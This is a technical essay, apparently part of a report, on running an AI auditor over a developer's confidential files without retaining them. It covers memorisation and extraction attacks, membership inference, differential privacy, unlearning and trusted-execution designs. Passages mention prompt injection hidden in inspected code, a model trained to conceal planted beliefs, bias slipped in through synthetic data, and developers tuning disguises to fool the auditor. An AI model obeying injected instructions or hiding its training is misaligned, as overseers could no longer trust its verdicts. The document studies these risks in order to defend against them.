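A 100-word lesson written in free text could also hold about 500 bits, at roughly one bit per letter, a common estimate for English, while the verdict holds two. The parties can cut the lesson to six bits by having the auditor choose from a list of 64 lessons agreed in advance. They can avoid the leak altogether by writing lessons from dummy files with planted breaches, which contain no real secrets. Those lessons will miss tricks that nobody thought to plant, but the parties can include the lessons in the auditor's agreed starting state without asking any developer for an exception.

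## Training the auditor on what it inspected

An inspecting party that wants a better auditor can also train the model on past inspections. Notes take up room in the context and help only while they are there. Training changes the weights, so whatever the model learns applies to every later run.

The most useful training examples would come from disputes. If the auditor answers *compliant* and a whistleblower later shows that the developer had hidden a banned training run inside an evaluation script, the inspecting party would have 400 kB of correctly labeled real files from a case its auditor got wrong. False alarms are useful too, because a developer who overturns a *breach* verdict has shown what innocent code can look like. But the inspecting party can train on these files only if it keeps them until the dispute ends, and keeping them that long breaks the one-hour limit.

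The copy in the weights is also the hardest to remove. Someone can find and delete a log or a note, but training spreads each example across billions of weights that also store everything else the model has learned. A model with 70 billion 2-byte weights takes up 140 GB both before and after training, so the file's size doesn't show whether the model has retained someone's code.

### What matching hashes prove

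Running a model reads its weights but doesn't change them. If the weight file has the same hash before and after an inspection, the inspection can't have added anything from the developer's files to it. Comparing the hashes takes minutes.

Comparing hashes checks only the files that the parties hashed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common training method that needs relatively little compute, freezes the original weights and stores what the model learns in a small separate file called an adapter. Someone who had trained the auditor this way could still show matching hashes for the original weights. The parties therefore need to hash everything the server loads as part of the model, and use remote attestation to show that the server really loaded those files. Comparing hashes also can't show whether the inspecting party took the inspected files elsewhere and trained a different model on them.

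Training the auditor always changes the hash of its weights. The parties cannot tell from the new hash what the model learned, so they have to assess how much of the developer's material someone could extract from the weights.

Training an auditor on the files it inspected may let more people try to recover a developer's secrets than keeping a log would. Both sides trust the auditor partly because both can hold its weights and test them. If the inspecting party trains it on one developer's files, the next developer, quite possibly a competitor, receives a copy of the trained weights before its own inspection. Withholding the weights would protect the first developer, but the second would then have to accept an auditor it couldn't examine.

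### Getting the text back out of the weights

*Memorisation* means the weights encode a piece of training text, so the model gives it a very high probability. *Extraction* means getting the model to output that text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers give the model 50 tokens from its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

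Secrets are much easier to extract from a model when they are repeated in its training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, took 800 email addresses and phone numbers and inserted each one between one and 50 times among 75,000 ordinary examples. They then fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters on the mixture, which means they trained finished models further on a smaller set of data. Their attacker could only send prompts to the model, and knew the text that came just before each secret. Two of the models revealed at least half of the secrets that appeared ten times. A third reached that level at 50 repetitions, and the fourth never did.

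Training logs are full of repetition. A setting used in 300 runs may appear in 300 configuration files, so the settings a developer relies on most are probably the easiest to extract.

The company that supplied the original model may be able to recover far more. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) played the part of a dishonest supplier. Before release, they trained open-weight models to repeat questions from their training data when given a special instruction. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 new examples, as a customer would. Through ordinary chat access, the instruction recovered up to 76.3% of the questions in those examples word for word in realistic conditions, and up to 94.9% when the attacker knew how the questions began.

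Zhang and colleagues trace the attack to a default setting in common training software that trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. In an inspection, the developer's files are the question and the verdict is the answer. Training the auditor to predict only the verdict would remove the basis for this attack, although the weight changes would still depend on the files.

An examiner who searches only for exact copies will miss most of what leaks, and a competitor would learn as much from a slightly reworded run log as from an exact one. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu et al., 2025) studied OLMo 2, a model with public training data. When prompted with only the markers that open a user's turn, the model produced text that often closely resembled examples from its later training. In one case it reproduced a maths question with its correct answer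 and working but changed some of the wrong options. A letter-by-letter comparison scored the match at 0.70, below the usual cutoff of 0.9, while a comparison of meaning scored it at 0.99. Overall, letter-by-letter comparison undercounted the extracted data at least tenfold.

### Detecting that the auditor trained on a file

An auditor can fail the deletion requirement even if nobody can recover the files from it. It fails if an examiner who already has the files can tell that the auditor read them.

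*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a test for whether a passage was in a model's fine-tuning data. The test needs only the passage, the fine-tuned model and the original model. Training on a passage raises the probability of each token that comes next in it. The push is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave that token, so it is strongest for tokens the model did not expect. The test therefore looks only at places where the fine-tuned model's best guess is wrong. Across those places, it adds up the increases in the correct token's log probability after fine-tuning, adds up the decreases, and divides the first total by the second. A high ratio suggests that the passage was in the fine-tuning data.

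The researchers fine-tuned models on 10,000 news passages of 128 tokens each. They set the test to flag 1% of passages that the models had never seen, and then measured how many of the training passages it caught:

| Model | All weights trained | Adapter only (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

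Training only an adapter helps a lot, but it helps less for larger models and when the examiner can combine many passages. On Python code, the test caught 38.8% of the passages used to train an adapter for a three-billion-parameter model. The running example's 100,000 tokens make about 781 such passages. If that rate carried over, the test would flag about 300 of them, compared with about eight if the auditor had never trained on the files, so an examiner could easily tell the two cases apart.

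Someone without the files could use the same test to check guesses, for example by writing a plausible log entry and seeing whether it scores unusually high. The test produces false alarms more often on short passages.

### Reading the subject from the model

Some methods reveal what a model was trained on without requiring a guess at the text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuned models with their originals on 10,000 samples of random web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At a middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's for the first five tokens of each sample and averaged the differences.

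The average encoded the subject of the training. When the researchers translated it into words for a model trained on false facts about baking, they got words like "culinary". When they added it to the model's activations as it wrote, the model drifted into baking instructions even on unrelated prompts.

The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had trained on. After asking the models five questions, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the results got most of the specific details right for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent for 1%.

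The models in this study had trained on one narrow subject, as an auditor fine-tuned on a single developer's files would. Adding an equal amount of unrelated text to the training data hid the subject from the agent. That defence failed against the method in *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), which found the subject even when there was twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data. The method needs only the scores each model gives to possible next tokens. It counts which tokens the fine-tuned model favours more than the original does on ordinary web text.

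Kocher and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI grading systems prefer, such as recipes with chocolate in them, and then to hide those beliefs. The model's most favoured tokens included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", and the list pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. An auditor trained on a developer's logs might similarly favour words like "sparse" and "router", and a competitor could infer from them roughly what the developer was working on.

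Other methods recover other information about a model's training. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of each kind of text in a model's training data, using only its weights and those of the original model. On a scale where 1 is the whole training set, the average error was as low as 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, both old, small models. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) used released weights to pick substitute training data from a large public collection, and a model trained on the substitute came close to the released one. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe in plain language how its training changed it.

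### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a calculation, which here is the finished weights. Let *M* be the training procedure, and let *D* and *D′* be two sets of training data that differ in one record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *O* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *O*] + δ

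A small ε means the results look almost the same with or without the record, and δ is a small allowance for cases where that fails. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that nothing anyone later does with the weights can weaken the guarantee, except training on the same data again.

Training software normally averages the weight changes computed from each example in a batch. The usual private method first limits the size of each example's change, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise to the total. In Noor and colleagues' tests, clipping alone raised the number of repetitions needed to extract half the secrets from 10 to 50 for one model and from 10 to 20 for another, but made no difference for a third. When noise was also added, at ε = 5, the attacks recovered no secrets, even those repeated 50 times.

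The guarantee is weaker than that result suggests. Suppose an examiner starts from even odds and must decide whether a record was in the training data. If δ is zero, the examiner will be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 73% for ε = 1 and 99.3% for ε = 5. Guaranteeing the 50.9% limit from the earlier example of good deletion would require an ε of about 0.036.

A second weakness is more serious for inspections, because the guarantee covers one record and a developer hands over many. Suppose a developer contributed *k* records. Let *D*₀ be the full training data, *D*₁ the same data with one of those records removed, and so on down to *D*ₖ, which has none of them. If δ is zero, applying the definition once for each record gives

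Pr[*M*(*D*₀) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *O*] ≤ … ≤ e^(*k*ε) Pr[*M*(*D*ₖ) ∈ *O*]

The developer as a whole therefore gets a guarantee of *k*ε. If training protects each record at ε = 1 and the developer contributed 1,000 records, its own ε is 1,000. The limit e^1000 has 435 digits, so it rules out nothing. A nonzero δ weakens the guarantee further because it also grows with each record. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the δ term passes 1 at the thirteenth record, and the formula then allows any result.

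The running example would have this problem. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each sequence counts separately, even if two contain the same text. The example's 100,000 tokens would fill 98 sequences, so with ε = 2 for each, the guarantee for the example's developer would be ε = 196.

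These are worst-case limits, and real attacks may extract much less. A secret repeated 50 times in Noor and colleagues' data had a formal ε of 250, and their attacks still didn't recover it. But a developer who fears a rival state has little reason to rely on the failure of three researchers' attacks. Training should therefore protect everything that one inspected party supplied as a single record.

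In principle, the software could protect a whole party by adding up the weight changes computed from that party's files, clipping the total, and adding enough noise to hide it. This is difficult with few parties because the noise is divided by their number. VaultGemma's training averaged about 518,000 sequences at each step, which made the noise very small. With twelve developers in place of those sequences, the same noise would be about 43,000 times larger relative to the average.

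Even protecting single passages reduces accuracy. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for a similar model trained without this protection. Its developers judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured the cost for fine-tuning. They took GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on subjects too recent for it to know. They then had the model write articles on those subjects and checked what share of its claims the real articles supported:

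| Subject | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without privacy | ε = 16 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI (124 articles) | 32.9% | 37.7% | 33.8% | 31.6% |
| Science (231 articles) | 52.1% | 56.1% | 53.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI articles, private training at ε = 16 kept less than a fifth of the improvement, and at ε = 8 the model did slightly worse than before fine-tuning. These privacy budgets protect passages of 512 tokens and are far looser than a developer would want. The researchers found that a fact has to appear several times before a privately trained model learns it.

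Differential privacy is a poor fit for learning from disputes, because the lesson of a dispute comes from one developer's files. A guarantee that covers all of a developer's files is meant to stop the model from learning anything found only in those files. The auditor could still use differential privacy to learn patterns that many developers share, but the parties can write those down without any training.

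### Removing the data afterwards

The only exact way to remove data from a model is to train it again without that data. This can be extremely expensive for a very large model, but fine-tuning is cheap. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned and tested each of their models in under an hour on one GPU. The inspecting party could fine-tune the original open-weight model again without the developer's files.

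But to do that, it would need the files of all the other developers, which it has promised to delete. The only exact removal method that meets the deletion requirement is to discard every trained version and return to the original weights, which erases everything the auditor learned from training on the files. The parties can confirm the original weights by their hash.

Approximate unlearning tries to avoid this by adjusting the finished weights until the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that most methods train the model further on the data it should forget, for instance by lowering the probability of that text instead of raising it. With these methods, the inspecting party would have to keep the developer's files to make the model forget them.

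The removal often doesn't last either. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) used three methods to make a seven-billion-parameter model forget hazardous biology, then trained the resulting models for another 200 steps of eight examples each. None of the methods withstood the extra training, which restored nearly all of the model's performance on the biology test. The paper's own method held up best when the new data was ordinary encyclopedia text but failed when the data was related to biology. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes such failures to current methods mostly altering the dominant components of a model's internal representations, which later training easily restores. Its own method targets the minor components and resists relearning better.

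Two other papers tested unlearning by training models on the forgotten data itself. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with standard methods quickly recovered the forgotten data. The paper's own method resisted better but still fell short of retraining. *BLADE* (2026) reports that a single pass through the forgotten data harmed both its own method and its strongest competitor. These tests are hard to interpret because a model trained on the data again may be learning it afresh.

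In *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues taught models 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses, then trained them on unrelated text until they gave fewer of the right addresses when asked. An attacker with access only to the resulting model generated guesses at name–address pairs, kept the ones the model was most confident in, and fine-tuned the model on those. Across six models, this raised the share of tested addresses the models gave correctly by 6 to 21 percentage points. In a control experiment, the same fine-tuning raised that share from 42% to 63% in a model that had learned the addresses but didn't improve one that never had, so the addresses must have left something in the weights.

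Li and colleagues mostly tested secrets that had faded through unrelated training, and their attack was much weaker after deliberate unlearning. It also did poorly on random pairings, which, unlike a company's email addresses, have no pattern to exploit.

Further training can also bring back secrets by accident. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that commercial models that normally don't quote copyrighted books began to reproduce long passages after fine-tuning. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, was enough to make them reproduce text from *The Handmaid's Tale*, by a different author. Training on simple machine-written stories had almost no such effect. An auditor that seemed to have forgotten a developer's code when the inspecting party tested it could therefore start quoting that code after a routine update. A fair test of unlearning should include a round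 of further training and a comparison model that never saw the files.

### Invented cases and separable modules

The safest way to train an auditor is on invented cases, like the dummy files that could supply its written lessons. After a dispute, the parties can write a fictional version of the case that keeps the trick but changes the code and numbers. The inspected party should check this version, because its writer has seen the real files and may copy more than the trick.

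The inspecting party also needs to check the practice cases. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) showed that fine-tuning on harmless-looking text can secretly give a model a chosen bias without lowering its scores on standard tests. Both stories and code could carry the bias under some conditions. A developer that supplied the practice cases might be able to make the auditor lenient towards its own style of code. The paper suggests screening the data with a trusted reference model, but warns that this may not catch everything.

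The other option is to keep what the auditor learns from one developer in a separate module. Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026) built such a system for personalised chatbots in *Separable Expert Architecture*. All users share a frozen base model and four adapters for different subjects. Each user also has a private folder of about 2 to 5 MB, which holds a small personal adapter, numbers that steer the model's style, and a record of which subjects the user prefers. User data never changes the shared weights, so deleting the folder removes everything the model learned from that person.

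Schneider and colleagues tested deletion by comparing the words the model used without the folder with those of a model that had never been personalised. The outputs were close enough in 82% of cases for one model and 89% for the other, and they attributed the failures to random variation in the model's writing. The test is weak evidence for deletion, because the first model's pass rate ranged from 24% to 97% depending on the threshold. The guarantee comes from the design, which an inspection can check more directly because the hash of the shared weights should never change.

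For an inspection, the developer could hold the module between visits and the inspecting party could hold its hash, as with the auditor's notes. The server would train the module on the developer's premises, load it when the inspecting party returned, and destroy it when the agreement ended. Neither side can read a module as it can read notes, so the inspecting party couldn't easily tell whether the developer's files had trained the auditor to overlook something.

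The module is also as sensitive as the files. At 2 to 5 MB, it is five to twelve times their size and could in principle hold a complete copy of them. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that someone who stole a module might be able to load it into a public copy of the base model. The method can't remove data already trained into a model's shared weights.

Training a module also leaves behind data that running a model doesn't. Training software usually saves intermediate versions of the module in case of a crash, and it keeps running averages of past changes to each number it trains. Both depend on the developer's files, so the parties would have to add them to the inventory and wipe them as soon as training ended.

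## Designing a run that keeps nothing

The parties can avoid most of this cleanup by preventing the server from making lasting copies. To do so, they settle every detail of the run beforehand and use a machine with no writable permanent storage.

### The procedure, step by step

In the running example, the server stands at the developer's site and has no outside connection. A run there has ten steps.

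1. The parties agree on the model, the prompt, the software image (one file holding the operating system, drivers and programs) and the permitted outputs. If the prompt were left open, the inspecting party could ask which of four data mixtures worked best, and four words would be enough to answer.
2. They exchange hashes of everything they agreed, and the developer hands over a hash of its files. Without hashes, the inspecting party could slip in software that keeps a log, and the developer could clean up its code after hearing the question. The developer should add a long random number to each small file before hashing it. A ten-line configuration file has few plausible versions, and anyone with the plain hash could try them all.
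3. They start the server from write-protected media, with no writable disk and no swap space. On an ordinary disk, session files and crash files would survive the power cut at the end.
4. The developer asks for remote attestation. It sends a new random number, and the hardware signs that number together with the hashes of the loaded software. Without this step, the developer has only the operator's word for what is running. If it reused an old number, the operator could replay a statement signed on a day when the server was honest.
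5. The auditor's software creates its encryption keys in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, and the hardware signs the public key that others will use to encrypt files for it. If the private key ever touched a disk, nobody could be sure of destroying it. If the hardware didn't vouch for the public key, the operator could substitute its own and read the files on their way in.
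6. The developer encrypts its files with that public key and loads them. Loading them any earlier would give them to software that nobody had checked.
7. The auditor runs with frozen weights, a cache that no other run can reach, and no telemetry, logs or crash reports. A shared cache would let a later user detect the files by timing, and the other features would write pieces of them elsewhere. The weights must stay frozen because training would store the files in them, as Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) pointed out about Apple's promise to retain nothing.
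8. A small separate program releases the verdict. It accepts only the four words and sends the answer at a fixed time. Without it, an instruction hidden in the files could trick the model into printing them. The fixed time matters because a verdict that might arrive at any second within an hour could carry almost 12 extra bits, six times as much as the word itself.
9. The software destroys its keys. Otherwise, anyone who had recorded the encrypted transfer and later obtained the private key could decrypt the files.
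10. The parties cut the power to the whole server. If they left it running, the 33 GB cache and the plain text in main memory could stay there until something overwrote them. Memory chips hold data briefly without power, and for longer when cold, so the parties should wait several minutes before anyone opens the case.

The attestation has to cover everything that handles the files. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) warn in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that protecting the model doesn't automatically protect the storage, tools and processor-to-GPU connections around it. If the auditor uses a program to search the code, that program has to run inside the same protected area.

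Even a server without disks has some permanent storage. The motherboard, network card and GPU keep their firmware (the low-level software that starts them) on chips that often hold several megabytes, so 400 kB could fit. This is a good reason to leave the server with the developer afterwards, since a copy hidden in the network card would then stay with the party that already owns the secret.

### Trusted capable model environments

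This procedure puts into practice an idea from Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google (2025). In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, they proposed that a language model could act as a trusted third party between people who don't trust each other, a set-up they call a trusted capable model environment.

A simple example is two people with fortunes A and B who want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. They agree on a model, a prompt that asks for "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise, and rules that A and B must be 32-bit integers and that the output must be one of those two words. Cryptographers solved this problem decades ago, but with a model the same arrangement also works for questions that nobody can write as a formula, such as whether a training script breaks a loosely worded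 rule.

The environment has to meet three conditions. Under *statelessness*, the model can't learn or retain anything from the data it handles. This prevents later leaks and stops the model from treating someone differently because of an earlier session. *Information flow control* fixes what may go in and out, and lets the users check that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force. The model must also be *trustworthy and capable*, meaning it can do the task and behaves as the parties expect.

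Shumailov and colleagues imagine an ideal version in which the model is built directly into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, place it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, give it only volatile memory, and switch the power off and on to reset it. The model can answer only with a number from 1 to 10.

Real hardware fell well short of this. They acknowledged that the secure modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200, the leading data-centre GPUs of the time, could not guarantee statelessness or keep the contents of GPU memory confidential, as CPUs can. Users would have to isolate the machine from the outside and take burdensome measures such as power cycling. Unlike the H100 driver's wipe, cutting the power also clears memory that the software never frees.

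Newer GPUs protect more of the data while they work. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors that forms one secure area covering GPU memory, registers and the links between chips. NVIDIA says its secure mode runs at up to 98% of normal performance. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported the launch in June 2026. These features make it harder for an outsider to read the memory during a run, but protecting data from outsiders does not erase it. The parties should still cut the power, which is easier with one small server than with a rack of 72 GPUs.

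Even with better chips, the proposal would still be open to attack, because full attestation requires everyone to see the software and the model. In practice, this means using an open-weight model, and Shumailov and colleagues note that an attacker with the weights can search offline for inputs that fool the model. A developer could test disguises for a banned training method on its own copy of the auditor until the auditor rated one *compliant*. The parties could make this harder by agreeing on, say, three models and twenty prompts, and drawing one combination at random after the developer has committed to its files. To be sure of passing, a disguise would then have to work against all 60 combinations.

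Shumailov and colleagues call the guarantees heuristic, because questions in ordinary language have no exact mathematical counterpart against which to prove an answer correct. This affects how far the parties can trust the verdict. Whether the memory is empty afterwards depends on the hardware and the procedure, not on how capable the model is.

### A first implementation

Duddu and He reported the first working version in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (September 2026). They ran three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on an H100 in its secure mode, attached to an Intel processor with a TEE called TDX. They tested answering questions about a private document, finding what several private collections have in common, and searching a private database.

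Duddu and He focused mostly on what the answers reveal, since a model may leak a secret in response to a clever prompt even inside a TEE. In the document task, attack prompts extracted protected details word for word every time from two of the models and 57% of the time from the third. To prevent this, they trained a small adapter that makes each model resist such prompts, and they had a second model check every answer and rewrite any that leaked. With both defences in place, the attacks succeeded about 1% of the time on each model.

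Answers to the document questions were almost as accurate as before, but scores on general tests fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. A model took 2 to 3 seconds to answer, the check added 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite added another 29.4 seconds.

An inspection with a four-word verdict needs little of this, because a simple program can reject anything else. The signed records are more useful. After each answer, the TEE produces

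σ = Sign(Hash(prompt, input record, model record, output), nonce)

where the input and model records are themselves signed hashes and the nonce is the fresh random number that the checking party chose. Anyone with the right hashes can later confirm that this model, given these files and this prompt, produced this word. Hashing the weights took about a minute at start-up, and in the document task the hardware signatures added at most 0.13% to the running time.

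These records cover what the machine computed, but not what data it still holds. Duddu and He set six requirements for their system, and statelessness isn't one of them. An operator could meet all six and still leave the cache in GPU memory for a week. Duddu and He also leave out side-channel attacks on the TEE, which infer secrets from physical traces such as timing, although they pad every answer to a fixed length so that each takes the same time.

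Duddu and He counted a leak only if it exposed something that an automatic detector had marked as sensitive, such as a name, place, date, email address or phone number. They acknowledge that the true leakage rate could be higher. This matters for inspections because a secret may contain none of these details. For example, the test would probably not have counted disclosure of the finding that training fails above 23% synthetic text.

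### Services that already run without storage

Apple and Google already process personal data on servers they designed to keep none of it. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that need a larger model than an iPhone can run. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell, the usual way for staff to log in and issue commands. Only logs of a type that Apple specified and reviewed in advance can leave the machine.

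The servers' disks are encrypted with a random key that a security chip replaces at every restart and never saves, so a reboot makes anything on them unreadable. Between reboots, the software deletes each request's data when the request finishes and periodically replaces the memory areas that handled it, in case any data was left behind. An inspection would need at least one reboot per run. A developer that fears a rival state may still prefer servers without disks, because the encrypted data remains on a disk after a reboot.

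Apple also lets outsiders check its software. It publishes the software images and records their hashes in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers that attest to running software recorded in that log.

One of Apple's main defences doesn't carry over to inspections. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might break into a server, so it hides which server handles each user's request. The attacker would get a small, random share of requests and couldn't target a particular person. In an inspection, however, both sides know which server will hold the developer's files and when.

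In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), hardware trust there rests on Nvidia's secure mode on the GPUs, Intel's TDX on the processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the company doesn't rely on these secure modes alone. Where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple requires attestation that rests on at least two independent vendors, and it keeps a permanent record of every machine in the fleet. Apple was still phasing in the full protections over the summer. An inspection could copy the two-vendor rule, so that a key stolen from one chipmaker would not be enough to fake an attestation.

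Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for its Gemini models. Google discards a user's data when the session ends, blocks shell access, and by default lets nothing leave through logs, monitoring or crash files. At launch, Google published hashes of its programs and planned to allow outside inspection of the attestation evidence in a later release.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to check the design. NCC Group (2025) found several problems, including timing differences in the relay that hides users' internet addresses, which might let an attacker unmask a user. The firm considered its coverage reasonable overall but limited for some components, including crash dumps and the controls on outgoing data, both likely places for data to be left behind. Trail of Bits lists a September 2026 audit of "Secure Server-Side Memory" for the same service.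 The title suggests that Google is adding a way to keep data between sessions, so an inspector relying on the 2025 description would need to check whether it still held.

### One long run or forty short ones

Suppose the inspecting party has 40 questions about the same 100,000 tokens of files, such as whether each of 40 banned techniques appears in the code. If the auditor answers them all in one long run, it reads the files once. If it starts a fresh run for each question, it reads 4 million tokens in total but carries nothing over from one question to the next.

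Fresh runs keep the answers independent. In a long run, a mistake in answer 3 stays in the context and can affect answer 30. So can an instruction hidden in the code, which the auditor might first read while working on answer 12. With fresh runs, the auditor also doesn't have to summarise its earlier work when the context fills up. However, it can't use a clue from one question to answer another, and the files stay on the server longer.

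At an assumed 5,000 tokens per second, the long run reads the files in 20 seconds and the 40 fresh runs take about 13 minutes. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) measured about 18 seconds to start a virtual machine inside a TEE, which adds 12 minutes over 40 runs. Hashing the weights is the slowest step. At the speed Duddu and He measured, it would take about eight and a half minutes for a 70-billion-parameter model, or nearly six hours if the server repeated it for every question.

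Omega, a system by Bodea and colleagues, avoids the start-up overhead by running many agents inside one protected virtual machine. It also gives the agents encrypted long-term memory and keeps a tamper-evident log of their actions. These features suit a company that wants to know what its agents did, but an inspection would have to switch off both the memory and the log.

A compromise gets most of the benefit of both. The auditor reads the files once, and the software saves a copy of the KV cache in GPU memory. For each question, the auditor starts from that saved copy, answers, and discards everything it added, so no answer can influence another. If each question takes 500 tokens, the auditor reads 120,000 tokens in total. This works only if the files come before the questions, because each cache entry depends on everything before it. The saved copy also has to stay in volatile memory, so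 that it is lost when the power is cut at the end.

All these designs can release the same amount of information. Forty two-bit answers total 80 bits, enough to describe a good deal of a developer's research. If the parties want only an overall verdict, a few lines of ordinary code inside the server can combine the answers, for example by releasing *breach* if any answer is *breach*.

For a single developer, the saved copy is usually better, since all 40 questions concern the same secrets. Between two developers, the parties should repeat the whole procedure, including the power cut.

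### How far to trust the chip

Remote attestation depends on nobody being able to extract the signing key inside the processor. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extracted such keys. Their attack, *TEE.fail*, uses a device placed between the processor and its memory to record all the data that passes. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that the attack came only weeks after two similar ones.

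The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same data written to the same place looks the same each time. The researchers watched for these repeats and recovered secret keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs, including attestation keys from some fully updated machines. An attacker with an attestation key can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. SecurityWeek reported that the stolen keys could also undermine Nvidia's secure GPU mode and let attackers run AI workloads without TEE protection. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix the problem.

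The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is a bigger concern in an inspection, where one party has the server in its building, than for a cloud customer. If the inspecting party hosts the server, it could fake the attestation, receive the developer's files and keep them all. If the developer hosts it, the developer gains nothing by stealing its own files, but it could fake a signed verdict of *compliant*. Hosting at the developer's site therefore largely solves the retention problem but makes the verdict easier to forge, so the inspecting party, rather than the developer, has to trust the chip.

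An operator can also attack a TEE by giving it old data. *Chimera* (2026) explains that TEEs, including Intel's and AMD's, let a program save its encrypted state to ordinary storage but can't detect whether the copy they load later is the latest. Suppose the auditor is allowed to answer 40 questions and records how many it has answered in an encrypted file. The operator copies the file before the first question, restores it after the fortieth and asks 40 more. This raises the limit from 80 bits to 160 without breaking the encryption, and the operator can repeat the attack.

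*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) distinguishes restoring old data from two related attacks, in which the operator installs an older version of the software with a known flaw or runs several copies of the same program at once. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes the usual defence against old data, a counter that only goes up. Each time the program saves its state, the system hashes the state together with the counter's current value and signs the result, so an old copy no longer matches the counter.

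Another advantage of the ten-step procedure is that a run that saves nothing has no old state to restore. But a crash loses the work, and the parties have to start again with a new attestation and fresh permission from the developer. Checking the exact hash of the software rules out older versions. To stop the operator from running a second copy, the developer can encrypt its files for one attested key and refuse to send them again without a reason.

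A TEE may be enough when a regulator inspects a company, especially if the developer's staff can see that nobody has opened the server. Rival states have more reason to worry, since each could test an attack on identical hardware for months before using it.

### Three computers in a sealed room

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that rival states should stop trying to build a chip that both can trust. Researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only the impurities that control its transistors. Because this added no components and left the layout unchanged, even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but Cankaya says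 they failed with all but extremely simple chips.

Arms control researchers have designed useful systems for narrow jobs. CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) takes radiation readings from a nuclear warhead, analyses them with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and gives inspectors only a yes-or-no result. TRIS (Trusted Radiation Identification System) does a similar job with custom hardware that performs one operation on a simplified radiation spectrum. Both let a machine process secrets that the inspectors may not see, as an AI auditor would. But a language model has billions of weights and runs on a very complex GPU, so the two sides can't inspect the whole computer in the same way.

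Cankaya's alternative is to use at least three computers that don't share a supplier. The inspected party trusts one, the inspecting party trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. The computers sit in a sealed room inside the inspected party's data centre, with no outside connection and with guards or cameras watching. Each receives the same files and does the same work. A verdict leaves the room only if all three computers reach the same one, and both sides see exactly what leaves. To forge a verdict of *compliant*, the inspected party would have to compromise the other two computers as well as its own.

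Cankaya designed the room for a wider system that checks samples of recorded data-centre traffic, but the room can run any agreed software. This includes AI inspectors like those in Agentic Witnessing, a scheme that also limits its auditor to a few fixed answers.

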